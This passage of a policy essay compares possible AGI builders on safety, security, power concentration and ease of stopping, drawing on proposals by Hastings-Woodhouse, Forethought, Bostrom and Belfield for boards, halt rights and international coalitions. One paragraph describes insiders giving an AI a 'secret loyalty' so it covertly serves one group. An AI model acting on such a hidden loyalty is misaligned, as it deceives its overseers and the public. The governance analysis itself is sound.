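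Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, even if AI advised it. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The dispute over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its controls on chips in foreign data centres.

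None of these agreements limits what either country may build. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to be a main subject.

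## How the outcomes compare on safety, security and power

Bessent assumes that it matters who builds AGI when he argues for keeping the American lead. It probably does, but the builder that looks best on one measure often looks bad on another. The table compares the present arrangement, development by authorised private companies, with a rogue company, a home-government project and a rival state's programme. The home government appears twice because a project that starts without a crisis could turn out very differently from one that starts in a crisis.

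| | Authorised companies | Rogue company | Home government, calm start | Home government, crisis start | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow, unless training becomes cheap | Slow at first | Fast once the money arrives | Limited by chips |
| Safety effort | Fair at best | Probably poor | Potentially good | Probably poor | Uncertain |
| Protection against theft | Weak against states | Weak | Potentially strong | Strong in principle, but rushed | Uncertain |
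| Concentration of power | Medium | High if it succeeds | High | Very high | Very high |
| Accountability | Fair | Almost none | Potentially good | Poor | Poor, and almost none to foreigners |
| Ease of stopping | Fair | Easy once found | Fairly easy | Hard | Very hard from outside |

These are rough judgements about a typical case, and several of them are open to dispute.

### Disputed ratings

Outside reviewers give even the most careful companies mediocre marks for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or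 dropped promises to pause development. The institute wants a ban on superintelligence, and reviewers who think AI is less dangerous might have given higher grades.

An American company and a Chinese one both failed, so nationality seems a poor guide to how careful a developer is. A Chinese state programme might be as careless as the Soviet laboratory that released anthrax over Sverdlovsk. It might also be more cautious than DeepSeek, because a government that greatly values control has good reason to fear losing control of an AI system.

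A rogue company would probably take less care than an authorised one. It couldn't ask outsiders to test its models, and it would have reason to finish quickly, before the police could raid it. But its founder might be careful, especially if they broke the ban because they feared somebody else's AGI.

Governments are better placed than companies to prevent the theft of AI models. RAND defines five levels of security for these models, and the top two are meant to stop determined states. In 2024 no AI company had reached even the third, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. A government could insist on intrusive background checks, travel restrictions and windowless rooms where phones are banned. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder. A government project started in a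 crisis would be under pressure to relax them.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse, for example by terrorists, as low under a US national project and high under today's private development, because a single project could limit who gets access. But they rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high under a national project and medium under private development. A government could restrain a company that abused its power, but there might be nobody who could restrain a government with its own AGI.

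The same concentration could make a project easier to stop. Barnett and Scher point out that a halt would involve fewer developers if the government had already brought them together. This only helps if the government wants to stop. Leaders who had started a project to beat China after months of public alarm would find it hard to tell voters they were pausing. Leaders who had started one without a crisis would find it easier, because they would have made fewer promises of victory.

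### What a calm start could buy

A government that starts before a crisis can decide how to control its project while nobody is demanding quick results. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes seven features to make one safer:

- Staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Anyone who objects to a decision can take it to a panel, through a representative if they want to stay anonymous.
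- Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. Longer halts need approval from more senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether the project may train a larger model or give an existing one more access.
- Auditors check the project's safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
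- An intelligence office tracks rivals and plans for emergencies such as theft, a threat of war or an attempted coup from inside the project.
- A national laboratory develops ways to verify an international agreement, including chips that refuse to run forbidden computations.
- The board limits how far AI may speed up the project's own research. A thirtyfold speed-up could require 30 times as much human checking.

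The board's veto is the strongest of these. The builders would need the board's approval before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model themselves and before giving it any new permission. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Approval would require more than a simple majority of the board. The US nuclear regulator similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

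Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. A project that followed a rule requiring one would therefore probably have to pause, possibly for a long time. A government with no rival close behind could accept the delay, but a government in a crisis would be tempted to drop the rule.

The intelligence office would have to be independent of the people building AGI, who could use exaggerated reports about a rival to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less cautious.

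Some of these features would be quick to introduce even in an emergency. Within days, managers could give staff the authority to halt a training run. But the board needs an act of Congress, and the tests for dangerous abilities need research that has barely begun. Prototypes of the special chips might take around 18 months of focused work, and deploying the chips could take several years. A project that started in a crisis would probably be training its models before the board, the tests or the chips were ready.

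But starting without a crisis also has drawbacks. A project with a budget the size of Strategic Computing's or the Human Genome Project's would struggle to hire frontier researchers, and its safety teams might have no advanced models to study. Congress might also see no reason to create a powerful board for a programme that few voters had heard of.

A government project that began without a crisis could still face one later. If a rival made a breakthrough three years into the project, the president might try to override the board. Setting up the board early would still have been useful, because abolishing a board that already has legal powers and experienced staff is harder than never creating one. The worst result would be if the government had built a laboratory but no safeguards before the crisis, because the crisis would then bring money and pressure to move quickly.

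### One Western project or several?

A state project might absorb all the private laboratories or exist alongside them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how much this would affect racing, theft and power in its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Merging the laboratories would end the race between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. The gain may be modest, because a government could also restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

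A single US project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling its chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which would allow it to slow down later, when the work became most dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China to centralise too.

It is similarly uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than separate companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target. If it grew larger than all the separate companies put together, spies would have more staff to recruit and more buildings to get into.

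The note draws firmer conclusions about power. With one project, no rival laboratory would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison. Insiders could also more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, meaning that it would covertly serve one person or group, because fewer outsiders could detect the loyalty.

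Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising AGI development would be good or bad, but its best guess is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power. It lists several ways this could be wrong. For instance, the government might be able to protect one project well but not five, or China might lack the chips to respond. A Chinese chip shortage looks more likely now than it did in 2024, given how far Huawei's output is behind Nvidia's. Forethought's conclusion also depends on its estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might accept more concentration of power in return for a better chance of slowing down.

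The note compares one project with several that are all doing well. If strong deterrents had stopped the companies, the alternative to a government project might be no Western project. Centralising would then reduce competition less, because most of it would already be gone, but the danger of a single unchecked project would be just as great.

A government could reduce that danger through the project's design. The note suggests that a central project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with several companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, separate companies could keep building AI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

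### Why a government might be more legitimate

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) at first seems to contradict the earlier conclusion. It considers what would happen if AGI sped up AI research so much that its first builder soon had overwhelming power. That builder might become a world government in practice, even if it had not planned to.

In such a case, a government would be a better builder than a company, according to the note. A company's AGI would by default obey its chief executive or board, and nobody designed corporate rules for governing a country, let alone the world. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and more experience of limiting political power. According to the note, the state would also probably take over a private project once it looked powerful enough, so the result would be a government project anyway, "set up in haste" and without allies.

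According to the note, a private company is the builder least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and has an army, whereas a state project has no authority above it. The note's preferred builder is therefore a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, so that each member could resist if another became authoritarian. Countries outside the coalition would receive assurances about their sovereignty and a share of the benefits.

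The two notes are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. The 2024 note weighs many effects of having one project or several. The 2026 note considers a single scenario and explicitly makes no overall recommendation. Both treat unchecked power as one of the main dangers. By their reasoning, a project run by a single government is more legitimate than a company but harder to restrain, and a coalition might avoid both problems.

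Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a coalition with a monopoly on AGI to regulated private companies, even though that would centralise development. Its main doubts are that such a coalition would be very unusual, might make slow or poor decisions, and could still concentrate power too much. Like Hastings-Woodhouse, it recommends working out the design early, in case a sudden political change makes leaders want a project at once.

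### Bostrom's open global investment model

Another approach is to keep AGI in private hands but spread ownership around the world, as Bostrom proposed in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Individuals, funds and foreign governments could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and could block a dangerous model. But it would promise not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell.

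Several measures would make that promise harder to break. Companies could put data centres in different countries, so that no government could seize them all. They could also give some foreign governments keys that keep the data centres running. If five countries held keys and the machines needed signals from at least three, any three could shut the machines down together, but one or two could not. Powerful people who owned shares would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure.

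Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than it sounds. An American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everybody has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, such a project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal but still extremely unequal.

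The model would strengthen the private incentive by reducing the risk of seizure. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of seizure from 40% to 10% would turn an expected loss of $10 billion into an expected gain of $35 billion.

The main objection is that no government can bind itself so firmly, and the United States under Trump perhaps least of all. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom replies that this affects how likely governments are to adopt the model, not whether it would be good. He adds that investors still buy American bonds, so they seem to trust the country's financial promises. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that defaults on its bonds soon finds it harder to borrow, but one that seized AGI might gain so much power that it no longer cared about investors. The Anthropic dispute also showed that officials can badly hurt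 a company without taking its property.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that it may be wrong to punish people after the fact for following the existing rules. Higher taxes on their gains would fit the model, as long as the rate stayed well below 100%.

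### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI with its allies and private companies, much as it developed the F-35 fighter. The partners would order the next generation of chips together and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build larger systems and gradually bring in the remaining private projects, partly by giving the partnership first claim on the best chips.

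Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, but last for feasibility. The national project is the most secure against theft, and the private one is the most feasible. He describes these rankings as a contribution to a debate rather than the last word.

Companies would keep some of the profit, because he thinks the government needs their willing help. Suppose governments paid half of the $100 billion cost in the earlier example, and in return the company's share of AGI's value fell from 30% to 20%. The company would still expect to gain $50 billion, but it would risk half as much money. A company that stayed out might be unable to buy the latest chips. The partnership could therefore replace a weak private incentive with a contract while discouraging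 competitors.

The most serious objection is that more partners mean more chances for spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Manhattan Project from Britain. Belfield replies that the data centres would be in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security, and that the US government already shares highly sensitive intelligence with close allies. He expects that the US would make the final decisions to avoid deadlock. The allies would mainly give advice, and could leave if they strongly disagreed.

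That answer weakens the allies as a check on American power. Forethought suggests a compromise based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite network. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing a model's weights, or changing the goals that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others.

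Neither version looks likely while companies can raise all the money they want. If investors had left, companies would have much more reason to join, and governments would have more reason to share the cost.

### Safeguards to put in place before strong deterrents

A government that deters its companies from building AGI gives up the builders it finds easiest to supervise, so it would first need to make the worse alternatives difficult.

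The government would first need to enforce its own ban, with records of who holds advanced chips and legal protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise the deterrent would mainly remove companies that obey the law. The government would also need rules for companies that give up on AGI. A company losing money may cut its security staff while it still has valuable model weights. It should have to protect or delete the weights and report any sale of its chips.

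The government's own laboratories need limits too. If the law stopped only companies, a president could start an AGI project with the chips and researchers the companies had left behind. Congress could prevent this by applying the ban to the government or by requiring approval from a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes. Legislators may find it easier to agree on either limit before a project exists, when neither party knows who will be in office to run it.

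A rival state is the hardest case because domestic law can't stop it. Ideally, both governments would be able to verify a halt before either imposed one. If they couldn't, the government deterring its own companies could at least keep its chip controls, so that the rival didn't get all the hardware those companies stopped buying.

A company can stay in business under liability and licensing rules by meeting their requirements, but the threat of seizure gives even a careful company a reason to move abroad or hide its progress. A government could therefore combine strict safety rules with Bostrom's proposed promise not to expropriate.

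If the government waited for every safeguard, companies with a C for safety would keep building in the meantime. It could require security standards, incident reports and outside testing without waiting, because most companies could comply without giving up on AGI. A ban, or liability large enough to drive companies out, would need more preparation. If the government believed that private AGI was only months away and very dangerous, it might have to impose one with few safeguards ready. With several years to prepare, it could announce the date in advance and set up the chip records, the board and the talks with its rival before the ban took effect.
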